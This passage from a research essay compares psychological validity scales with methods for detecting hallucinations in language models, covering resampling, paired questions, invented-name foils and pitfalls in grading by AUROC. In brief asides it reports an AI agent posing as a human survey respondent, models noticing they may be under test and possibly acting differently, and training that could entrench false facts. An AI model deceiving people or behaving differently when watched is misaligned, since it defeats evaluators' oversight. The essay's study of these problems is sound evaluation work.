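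Training could make coherent errors more common. Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer to a question when related or unrelated text came before it. On 100 newly learned facts, its average accuracy under misleading pressure was 61%, compared with 33% for the best alternative training method. They warn that someone could use the same technique to make false information resistant to correction. Training a model this way on a false fact may also remove the contradictions that paired questions are meant to detect, though they did not test this.

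### Choosing pairs that work on models

The MMPI's developers kept pairs of items that people rarely answer inconsistently. Engineers could select question pairs in a similar way, but they can't reuse a fixed list, because every new factual question needs its own partner. They would instead have to calibrate the method of writing partners, such as a template or a prompt that asks a model to write a consequence question.

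An engineer could start with several hundred questions that have known answers and sample the model repeatedly on each. The engineer would then keep the questions on which all the samples agree and write several kinds of partner question for each. The best kinds would be those whose answers rarely contradict the model's right answers and often contradict its wrong ones. If a paraphrase only swaps two words, its answer might never contradict the original answer, even when the original is wrong.

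The number of questions also matters. If a method contradicts 10 of 200 right answers, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. In the 1,000-answer example, that range means about 22 to 72 false alarms. Repeated errors are harder to collect. If a method is tested on 80 of them and contradicts 30%, its true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 41%.

The questions should have varied answers, so that a model can't score well by always saying "yes", as it could on SAC3's prime number questions. The engineer should also measure the final rates on new questions, because the method that scores best among many may have done so by chance.

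Consequence questions would need the most care. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write questions about the prerequisites, consequences and associations of 2,000 facts, then filtered the questions through automatic checks and expert review. This left an average of almost eight questions per fact.

They scored each fact by multiplying the model's accuracy on the main question by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the related questions. If the model always gets the main question right, and gets three related ones right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time, the score is 1 × ∛(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3), or 0.6.

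The researchers applied this score to facts that models had answered correctly in nearly every sample, then had simulated peers push a wrong answer. For one Qwen3 model, accuracy fell to 82% on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and to 71% on the 35% with the lowest. The related questions therefore revealed differences between facts that resampling had missed. But calculating the score requires the right answers, and the test included only facts that the model already answered correctly, so the result doesn't show that related questions can detect errors.

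To find out whether paired questions expose errors that repetition hides, researchers would need to ask such questions about consistently wrong answers and count the contradictions without using the answer key. They should also compare the results with asking the model once whether its answer is correct, and with using a second model, because either might catch the same errors with fewer calls.

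## Whether trick questions predict errors on ordinary ones

A paired-question check needs a new partner question for every answer. An engineer could instead ask a model a set of trick questions once and use the results to decide how much to trust its answers to ordinary questions. There are three kinds of trick question, and they test different things.

| Kind | Example | Response that counts against the respondent |
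|---|---|---|
| Infrequency item | "I have never used a computer" (in an online survey) | "True" |
| Foil | "How familiar are you with cholarine?" | Any claim to know it |
| Unanswerable question | "Who won the 1897 football World Cup?" | Any name |

Someone who fails the infrequency item probably didn't read it, but a careful reader may still claim to know cholarine, which is an invented word. The World Cup question has a false premise, because the first tournament took place in 1930. A question can also be unanswerable because a detail is missing, as in the altered questions in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), or because it asks about something invented. The test set in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) includes questions with false premises, questions about made-up words, and real questions with one noun replaced by a made-up thing.

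Many AI tests combine a foil with an unanswerable question by asking for details about an invented thing. A model accepts the foil if it responds as though the thing were real. Scoring is easy because any details the model gives must be false.

### Items that a capable model always passes

Like attentive people, capable language models rarely fail infrequency items. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to fill in surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood prompted the model to act like a human respondent but gave it no guidance on particular questions.

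A model can pass every trick question by reading carefully and still not know the facts that ordinary questions ask for, such as a person's birthday. Its score would be the same whether 5% or 50% of its factual answers were wrong, so the score can't predict its errors. Trick questions may still identify a very weak model, like the one that answered "true" to nearly everything on the MMPI.

Survey researchers have had the same problem when trying to tell AI programs from people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI programs and on 211 people who took the survey in person. On some tests, fewer than 2% of the people and fewer than 5% of the AI programs failed, so those tests could not separate the two. Five others worked because they relied on things AI does differently. One measured typing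 rhythm, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only a program would read. Together, these five flagged every commercial AI program given only simple instructions, and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people.

Infrequency scales can also miss models that answer abnormally in other ways. In *The Average Patient* (2026), 17 models played psychiatric patients and reported more symptoms than comparable real patients. An index that counts extreme answers to rare items flagged none of the simulated patients from 14 of the models, because these patients exaggerated by reporting many symptoms, not by giving rare answers. Engineers who want to predict factual errors likewise need questions that test how a model behaves when it lacks information.

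### The overclaiming technique

Foils, which are made-up items mixed in with real ones, are better suited to this. Delroy Paulhus and three other psychologists described their use in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003). People rate how familiar they are with a list of names, events and terms, 20% of which are foils. One such list includes the real term "hydroponics" and the invented term "cholarine".

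Counting the foils a person claims to know isn't enough, because someone who claims to know nothing would get a perfect score. The technique therefore also uses the real items and calculates two scores from signal detection theory. If H is the share of real items claimed and F is the share of foils claimed, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias = ½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The first score, d′, measures how well the person separates real items from foils. The second is positive for people who tend to claim knowledge and negative for people who tend to deny it. (Many textbooks reverse its sign, but *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* describes it as increasing with claims.)

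| Real items claimed | Foils claimed | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| 95% | 50% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

These three people are almost equally good at telling real items from invented ones, although one claims to know ten times as many foils as another. They differ mainly in how readily they claim to know something.

In people, accuracy and overclaiming scores measure different traits. Paulhus and Harms (2004), in *Measuring cognitive ability with the overclaiming technique*, found that accuracy was strongly associated with scores on two IQ tests. In the 2003 study, overclaiming correlated with other signs of an inflated self-image but was independent of cognitive ability. A psychologist would therefore not expect to learn how much someone knows just from the number of foils they accept.

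Bias may matter more for a model than for a person. A person who falsely claims to have heard of cholarine only marks a form, but a model with the same bias will go on to describe cholarine, and may also describe a real substance it has no information about.

*Vocabulary overclaiming* identifies two weaknesses in the technique. The choice of foils can affect how many of them people accept, since some sound more familiar than others. Also, claiming to know a real item doesn't prove that someone knows it. Engineers can address the second weakness by asking the model to define the term and checking the definition.

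### A perfect score in 2023

Speed, who gave GPT-3.5 the MMPI, also gave it Paulhus's questionnaire, hoping to measure the model's tendency to hallucinate. GPT-3.5 got a perfect score twice, so Speed dropped the questionnaire from later sessions.

This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 never invented things. A 150-item list contains only 30 foils, and a model that accepts 5% of foils on average would accept none of the 30 about 21% of the time. The model may also have seen the questionnaire during training. Speed thought this was not a major concern because many of the tests were hard to find, but *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) describes it as a risk for established questionnaires.

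Capable models also recognize most real items, which makes d′ less useful. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a memory test. The models identified nearly all the target items, so differences in d′ reflected only false alarms and no longer showed which models were better at telling the two kinds of item apart. An overclaiming test for models therefore needs obscure real items as well as new foils.

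### Newly invented names

Researchers have since built much larger tests with names that can't have been in a model's training text. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, made 8,000 names by mixing parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They also used language models to generate names for 1,950 fictional businesses, events and products. Two models proposed names and a third combined them, because models often classify their own inventions as fake. The researchers then tested 13 models with prompts about the invented names, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica."

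How often models accepted a foil depended heavily on its type. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69% of the mixed names but only 10% of the invented businesses, events and products. The models' rankings on the two sets agreed only moderately (Kendall's tau of 0.59, where 1 is full agreement).

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, created more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. They found that the form of the question also affects how often models accept foils. Six widely used open models accepted 16% of foils when asked whether the thing exists, but 33% when asked what it means. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% of the invented terms when asked about existence and 35% when asked about meaning. This could be another reason for GPT-3.5's perfect scores, because asking how familiar something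 is presupposes its existence less strongly than asking what it means.

A model may accept few foils just because it is cautious. In the same study, the models that rejected the most foils also tended to decline more questions about common, real things. Bang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the Gemma models rejected invented medicines but also refused to give information about real ones.

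### Do models that accept foils make more errors?

Bang and colleagues also asked the 13 models 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia. They don't report whether the models that accepted more foils made more errors, but their published figures are enough to calculate it. Across the models, the share of foils accepted correlates at 0.68 with the share of attempted real questions that a model got wrong. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

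This is some support for trick questions, but an engineer might learn nearly as much by counting how often a model declines real questions, which requires no invented names. The share of real questions that a model declines correlates at −0.62 with its share of wrong answers and at −0.70 with the share of foils it accepts. Models that rarely decline accept more foils and also attempt more questions that they can't answer. After allowing for how often each model declines, the correlation between foils accepted and wrong answers falls to 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models.

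Foil acceptance is also unrelated to how much a model gets right. Its correlation with the share of all the real questions answered correctly is −0.06. Five of the models accepted almost the same share of foils but differed greatly on real questions:

| Model | Foils accepted | Real questions declined | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 64% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 23% | 76% |
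| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41% | 19% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 45% |

Within a family of models, the one that accepts more foils can have a lower error rate on the real questions it attempts. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 24% of foils and was wrong on 37% of the real questions it attempted, while the 8B version accepted 13% of foils and was wrong on 48%. The 8B model declined 83% of the real questions, so its low score on foils reflects a tendency to decline more than knowledge.

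Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models abstained on invented, rare and common things, using two sets of things and four kinds of question. Across the 64 combinations, abstention on invented things correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real things, but at only 0.32 with abstention on common ones. So foils may be a reasonable guide to how a model treats obscure subjects, where it is most likely to lack information. However, the 64 combinations come from only eight models, and part of the correlation may arise because some kinds of question lead to more abstention than others. Jung and Gonen also measured whether the models abstained, not whether their answers about rare things were right.

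### Evidence from a single subject

A correlation across models helps an engineer choose between them. To check one model's answers about bacteria with foils, for example, the engineer would want to know whether that model's foil acceptance predicts its errors on that topic.

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. They invented 200 names of bacteria, 50 by each of four methods: combining English words ("Amber Field"), combining Latin-sounding words ("Solispira lumina"), pairing a real genus with an invented species (*Mycobacterium ferrum*), and pairing an invented genus with a real species (*Temporibacter coli*). They then asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each name as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if it wasn't a real species.

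GPT-5-nano accepted one name in 200, and Llama 3.2 3B accepted 92%. The wording of the prompt strongly affected some models. For example, Llama 3 8B accepted 97.5% of the names with a short prompt that allowed "NA", and 74% with a longer one that also defined the levels of knowledge.

The researchers separately tested 31 models on the traits of 3,876 real species, such as shape and whether they form spores. But they do not report a correlation between accepting invented bacteria and making errors about real ones. The project's website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, only suggests that models that invent details about fictional species may also do so for obscure real ones.

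Even if the researchers had found a correlation, model size might have explained it. Larger models were more accurate about traits and generally better at rejecting invented names. A useful test would compare models of similar size, or one model across many subjects.

They did find that models were more accurate on *real* species they claimed to know better. Accuracy averaged 72.6% when models rated their knowledge of a species as limited, 76.2% when moderate and 79.7% when extensive. Unlike a foil score, this rating applies to a particular species, so it can differ from one answer to the next. But a gap of seven percentage points is too small to identify many of the wrong answers.

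*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) provides further evidence, from models that answer questions about a set of documents instead of from memory. DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered 95.1% of questions about facts that were in the documents, slightly more than GLM-4.6 (93.8%). But on trick questions about facts that weren't there, DeepSeek-V3.1 made something up 17.3% of the time, much more often than GLM-4.6 (9.7%).

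Overall, models that accept more foils seem to make more errors when they answer real questions, but this may be largely because they decline less often. None of these studies reports a correlation for errors within one subject.

### From judging a model to judging an answer

A foil score applies to the model as a whole. If a model accepts 40% of foils, its score is 40% both for its answer about Einstein's birthday and for its answer about Kalai's. The score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting that model's wrong answers, because every comparison between a wrong answer and a right one is a tie. This would be true even if foil scores perfectly predicted which models make the most errors.

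Foils from the same subject as the question could help. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about history, of which 10% are wrong, and 500 about bacteria, of which 40% are wrong, and that it accepts more invented bacteria than invented battles. If the engineer gives each answer the foil score for its subject, the AUROC for all 1,000 answers is 0.70. Within each subject it is 0.5, because every answer has the same score, so the score can't identify which answers about bacteria are wrong. The example also assumes that the model accepts more foils in the subject where it makes more errors, and nobody seems to have tested whether this is true.

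Making foils for a particular subject is fairly easy. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that learns which letters tend to follow each other in real names, such as those of cities or drugs, and generates new names with the same patterns. The researchers then remove any that match real names. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) uses invented concepts for each subject, such as "the Mercer-Higgins exception" for ethics. But the engineer would need many foils, because if a model accepts 20 of 50, its true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%.

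The foils should also cover the same kind of fact as the ordinary questions. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 invented subjects and found that the rate of made-up answers varied with the relation in the question. An engineer who wants to check a model's answers about birthdays should therefore ask for the birthdays of invented people, not their occupations.

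With such closely matched foils, an engineer could estimate how many answers are guesses without an answer key. Suppose a model gives a date for 920 of 1,000 real people and for 80% of invented people. If it treats unfamiliar real people like invented ones, and K is the number of real birthdays it has learned, then

920 = K + 0.8 × (1,000 − K)

This gives K = 600, so about 320 of the 920 answers, or 35%, are guesses. If the model gave dates for 640 real people and 10% of invented ones, K would still be 600, but only 40 of the 640 answers, or 6%, would be guesses. The correlation between invented and rare things in PhantomBench somewhat supports the assumption that models treat them alike, but the estimate doesn't show which answers are guesses.

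Foils might reveal more about a repeated default answer, such as the "politician" that Chauhan's models sometimes gave for an obscure person's occupation. An engineer could ask for the occupations of 20 invented people with similar names. If the model usually replies "politician" for them too, its answer about the real person probably doesn't depend on who the person is. This check for fixed responding within one type of question could expose some errors that resampling misses. It could also cast doubt on correct answers, since some obscure people really are politicians. None of these studies tested this use of foils.

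Foils can't expose a learned falsehood, since a model could reject every invented country and still name Sydney as Australia's capital. Jung and Gonen point out that web search often helps commercial models reject invented names, because the search finds nothing. But a search for a rare real term may return a few pages, and the model can still make things up about the term. Good results on foils with search on may therefore not carry over to rare real terms.

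A model might also behave differently if it recognizes a question as a test. In alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, some models have written that the situation might be a test. That doesn't show how often models recognize foils. Engineers could reduce the risk by scattering foils among ordinary questions, as the overclaiming questionnaire does.

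## How the two bodies of validity evidence compare

Psychologists and engineers both use AUROCs to describe how well their checks work, and the figures often fall between 0.7 and 0.9, but the evidence behind them differs a great deal. The last row of the table covers incremental validity, which is how much a new measure improves prediction beyond existing measures.

| | Human validity scales | Resampling detectors | Paired-question checks | Model validity screen |
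|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as the truth | Instructions to be careless, or random answers that researchers inserted | A grade for each answer, mostly from an AI judge | An answer key or a grade for each answer | An answer key |
| Who or what researchers tested | Conscripts, online workers, altered questionnaires | Dozens of models, from 2023 to 2026 | A handful of models, mostly from 2023 and 2024 | 20 models in the main study |
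| Accuracy | AUROC of 0.77 to 0.93 (personal reliability) | Average AUROC of 0.79 in 2024 and 0.76 in 2026 (semantic entropy) | AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 (paraphrases, GPT-3.5) | Average AUROC of 0.62 for the confidence of models that passed (0.64 after Cacioli corrected the data) |
| Performance at a low false-positive rate | At 5%, three bogus items caught 47% and all 14 indices caught 73% | At about 3%, SelfCheckGPT caught 22% of GPT-4o's errors | At about 4%, MetaQA caught 46% of GPT-4o's errors | 2% to 3% of simulated models that respond at random pass |
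| Tests on new samples | Yes for single indices, no for the combined weights | Yes, on many question sets | On a few question sets | Only on other halves of the same items |
| Independent replication | Yes | Yes, with AUROCs from about 0.5 to 0.9 | One for SAC3, with a worse result | None |
| Incremental validity | Little evidence that screening improves predictions | Adds to stated confidence in most subjects | Untested for repeated errors | None shown over an ordinary test of confidence |

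The human and AI studies have opposite weaknesses. Goldammer and colleagues knew whom they had told to answer carelessly, but those people were acting. AI researchers study errors that models really made, but someone has to decide which answers are errors, and researchers often leave that to a program that misjudges many answers.

The scales for people also have a better record of replication. Goldammer and colleagues cite experiments by two other research groups in which personal reliability worked well. All the evidence for the model validity screen comes from one researcher, Cacioli. In April, Cacioli screened the 20 models on a random half of the items and measured how informative their confidence was on the other half. In all 1,000 random splits, the valid models' confidence was more informative on average than the invalid models'. But the data still included the faulty responses from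 DeepSeek-R1, and both halves came from the same models and tasks.

Few AI studies report performance at a low false-positive rate. The table's two figures for GPT-4o come from the test of MetaQA on common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered about 670 of the 817 questions correctly, so MetaQA's 24 false alarms amount to about 4% of the correct answers, and SelfCheckGPT's 20 to about 3%. MetaQA caught twice as many errors, but SelfCheckGPT was at a disadvantage because resampled answers vary little at the test's temperature of 0.1. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) set the cutoff to flag 10% of correct answers. At that cutoff, detectors that used only token probabilities caught few of the model's high-confidence errors.

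### Why the AUROCs can't be ranked

A validity scale uses a whole questionnaire to assess one person, whereas a hallucination detector has to assess a single answer. The higher figure for validity scales (0.93, compared with 0.79 for resampling) therefore does not show that they work better.

Suppose again that a careful person contradicts themselves on 10% of same-meaning pairs and someone who answers by flipping a coin does so on 50%. A scale with one pair has an AUROC of 0.70, a scale with five has 0.92, and a scale with 50 has almost 1, although the individual pairs are no better. An engineer could add up evidence in the same way to judge a whole model, but a user who asks for a birthday wants to know about that one answer.

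The cases also differ in difficulty. Someone who ignores all 60 items differs from a careful reader about as much as possible, while a wrong date may differ from the right one by a single digit. Even one detector's AUROC can vary widely with the cases. *HALP* (2026) describes a detector for models that answer questions about images, whose AUROC ranged from 0.456 to 0.863 across eight areas of application.

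Comparing AUROCs can be misleading even when the task stays nearly the same. The three bogus items had an AUROC of 0.76 in Goldammer and colleagues' first study and 0.83 in their second, but at a false-positive rate of 5%, the items caught 47% of the fully careless people in both studies.

### Grading answers by word overlap

To calculate a hallucination detector's AUROC, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a short reference answer by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The precision, P, is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and the recall, R, is the length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is 2PR/(P + R), and researchers often count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3.

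Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". The answer "It is Paris" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.50 and passes. "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6, so it scores 0.29 and fails, although it is just as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much this matters. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer three sets of questions, then graded the answers once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table shows the average AUROCs of three of the detectors tested. Perplexity measures how low a probability a model assigns to its own words, and Eigenscore measures how much its internal states vary between samples.

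| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, AI judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Eigenscore was the best of the three under word overlap, but semantic entropy was the best under the AI judge. Perplexity had the largest single drop, from 0.852 to 0.584, on Mistral's answers to real Google searches. The paper reports this drop as 45.9% of the lower score, but it is 31% of the original score.

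Semantic entropy still performed fairly well. Farquhar and colleagues had also used GPT-4 to grade the short answers in their own tests, so the problems with grading by word overlap don't undermine their average of 0.79.

Answer length explains much of the distortion. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, so a detector that gives long answers high scores will seem to work. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC on the Google searches rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained nothing new.

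Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that any bias shared by the detector and the grader distorts AUROC rankings. They tested seven grading methods and found that AI judges were the least biased by length.

### Grading by AI judges

AI judges also have problems. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with human labels for 900 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who independently labeled 300 of the answers had a kappa of 0.81.

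The prompt strongly affected GPT-5.4's results as a judge but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.7's. With a prompt to look for anything that the reference answer didn't support, GPT-5.4 had a kappa between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. It rejected 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers, apparently because they included true details that were missing from the short reference. With a prompt to reject only contradictions and false details, its kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's kappas were 0.69 to 0.74 with the stricter prompt and 0.71 to 0.76 with the more lenient one.

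Valjakka and colleagues studied only the labels, but wrong labels also change a detector's AUROC. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for random mistakes. If A is the true AUROC and a grader flips a share p of the labels at random, then

observed AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

When right and wrong answers are equally common, flipping 10% of the labels lowers the observed AUROC from 0.79 to 0.73. If only 10% of the answers are wrong, the same rate of flipping lowers it to 0.64, because half the answers labeled wrong are actually right.

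Labeling mistakes that aren't random can make a detector look better than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduced errors into 15% of the labels in several ways. Random errors made the detectors look worse than they were. When a language model supplied the wrong labels, detectors based on language models looked better than they were. Paired-question checks might benefit from the same bias, since most of them use a language model to compare answers.

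The choice of judge also adds noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, a detector's AUROC can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a margin of error of about ±0.08. In the original tests of SAC3, paraphrasing improved on resampling by only 0.05 to 0.08. Part of the noise cancels when the same judge grades both methods, but not when someone compares AUROCs from different studies. Averaging over four judges roughly halves the standard deviation.

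Researchers can also pick a grader that favors their method, whether or not they mean to. Semantic entropy was among the three best detectors in 13% of the tests with an average over several judges, and in 33% with the most favorable grader for each test. For a simpler detector, which uses only the probability of the least likely token, the share rose from 13% to 50%.

In some question sets, the wording of an answer can reveal whether it is correct. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) retested 22 detectors, partly on HaluEval, which supplies a correct and a false answer to each question. A program that only compared the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that reads a model's internal states scored 0.96 on the supplied answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. On a different set, SelfCheckGPT averaged only 0.56 over 12 models. These figures need some caution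 because the paper's text and tables disagree in places. For example, according to the text, no detector scored above 0.57 on one set, but the table includes a score of 0.78.

### Does a detector add anything to answer length?

Even with accurate labels, a complicated detector may be measuring something simple. In the tests in *The Illusion of Progress* that gave the models a few example answers and used the AI judge, the average length of the samples had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 and 0.73, only 0.05 and 0.02 higher.

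A direct test of incremental validity starts with length and measures how much other information improves the prediction. *HalluCXR* (2026) includes such a test for AI interpretations of chest X-rays. Length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other feature raised it to just 0.858.

Answer length alone can be a useful warning sign. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. But length did not explain the performance of all the detectors.

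A detector's score can also correlate with length because wrong answers tend to be longer. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checked for this by controlling for whether each answer was right. The correlation between Llama's confidence and answer length then shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA, where confidence still partly tracked length.

Psychologists' own scales often fail to meet the standard of incremental validity, as the dispute over the McGrath review showed. Resampling has met part of this standard, because agreement between samples improved on stated confidence in most of the subjects that Del and colleagues tested. To meet it, paired questions would have to improve on resampling, and a model validity screen would have to predict something that an ordinary test of the model's confidence doesn't.

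### What a flag is worth

The usefulness of a flag also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are actually bad. If b is the base rate, s is the share of bad cases that a test catches and f is its false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the three bogus items caught 47% of careless people and the combined indices caught 73%. The next table shows what share of each method's flags would be correct at different base rates of carelessness.

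| Share of respondents who are careless | Correct flags if the test catches 47% | Correct flags if the test catches 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 43% |
| 10% | 51% | 62% |
| 15% | 62% | 72% |
| 50% | 90% | 94% |

The first three rows cover the range that Bowling and colleagues consider realistic. The last row matches the experiments, in which about half the questionnaires were filled out carelessly. A psychologist who saw only the experimental results might expect nine out of ten flags to be correct, but the true figure in an ordinary survey could be one in three.

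A stricter cutoff makes flags more reliable but misses more people. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the bogus items caught 16% of the fully careless people in the first study, and the combined indices caught 66%. With a base rate of 10%, 64% of the flags from the bogus items would be correct, compared with 88% of those from the combined indices. As before, the figures for the combined indices are probably too high.

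Base rates vary even more for language models. In Cherif's tests, the hallucination rate was 37 times as high in one subject area as in another. Suppose the rates were 2% and 74%, and a detector caught half the errors in both areas with a false-positive rate of 5%. Only 17% of its flags would be correct in the first area, compared with 97% in the second. For the same reason, a detector's flags become less trustworthy as a model makes fewer errors, even if the detector still catches the same share of errors and has the same false-positive rate.

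### A study that could decide the matter

No study described so far compares resampling with paired questions, using equal compute, on answers that a model repeats every time. Such a study would need models from several developers. The researchers would use some models to calibrate their methods of writing partner questions, as described earlier, and to choose a cutoff. They would then test the same methods and cutoff on new questions and on models from other developers.

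A consistency check would also need to be tested on models that were not used to calibrate it, because Ermilova and colleagues found that their detectors carried over unevenly to other models and subjects. A detector trained on one subject could work on another even when the reverse was not true.

Each test model would answer every question ten times at a temperature of 1, and the study would focus on questions whose ten answers all have the same meaning. The researchers should fix the number of samples in advance, because the more samples they take, the more likely they are to find a different answer and stop counting an error as repeated. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar point about sorting wrong answers by whether any paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting produces the right one. Trying more variations can show that a model is able to answer a question,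 but can never show that it is unable to.

The researchers would then spend ten more calls to the test model on each unanimous answer, in two separate ways:

- **Resampling only:** ten more samples of the original question.
- **Mixed:** one call to write five partner questions, five calls to answer them, and four more samples of the original question.

A small separate model could do all the comparisons between answers. The extra samples give resampling a fair chance of detecting inconsistency. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten more samples have a 40% chance of including a different answer.

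The main result would be the share of unanimous errors that each approach catches when it wrongly flags 5% of the unanimous correct answers. To reliably distinguish a 25% catch rate from a 10% one, the researchers would need about 100 unanimous errors from each model. In the earlier example, a model made 80 such errors in 1,000 answers, so this would take about 1,250 questions per model.

People should grade the unanimous answers, with instructions not to reject true details just because the reference answer lacks them. Researchers should also report results separately for short and long answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector whose AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four quarters of the range of lengths. To test incremental validity, researchers should check whether partner questions still help after accounting for answer length, stated confidence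 and the model's verdict on its own answer.

The same data could test Cacioli's screen. The researchers would screen each model on one set of questions and measure how informative its confidence is on a second set. They would then check whether the screen's verdict predicts the second-set result better than the AUROC of the model's confidence on the first set does.

Resampling would be enough if ten more samples caught about as many unanimous errors as the mixed approach, or if partner questions added no information beyond length, stated confidence and the model's own verdict.

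The case for borrowing from psychology would be strong if the mixed approach, using the original cutoff, caught clearly more errors on models not used in calibration. The corresponding result for the validity screen would be a verdict that improved on the earlier AUROC.

Sceptics would be right if partner questions worked on the calibration models but, on other models, the answers to them contradicted right answers about as often as wrong ones. Partner questions might instead work on new models only after recalibration. A fixed scale would then not transfer, but engineers could still use the method if they graded several hundred answers for each new model.
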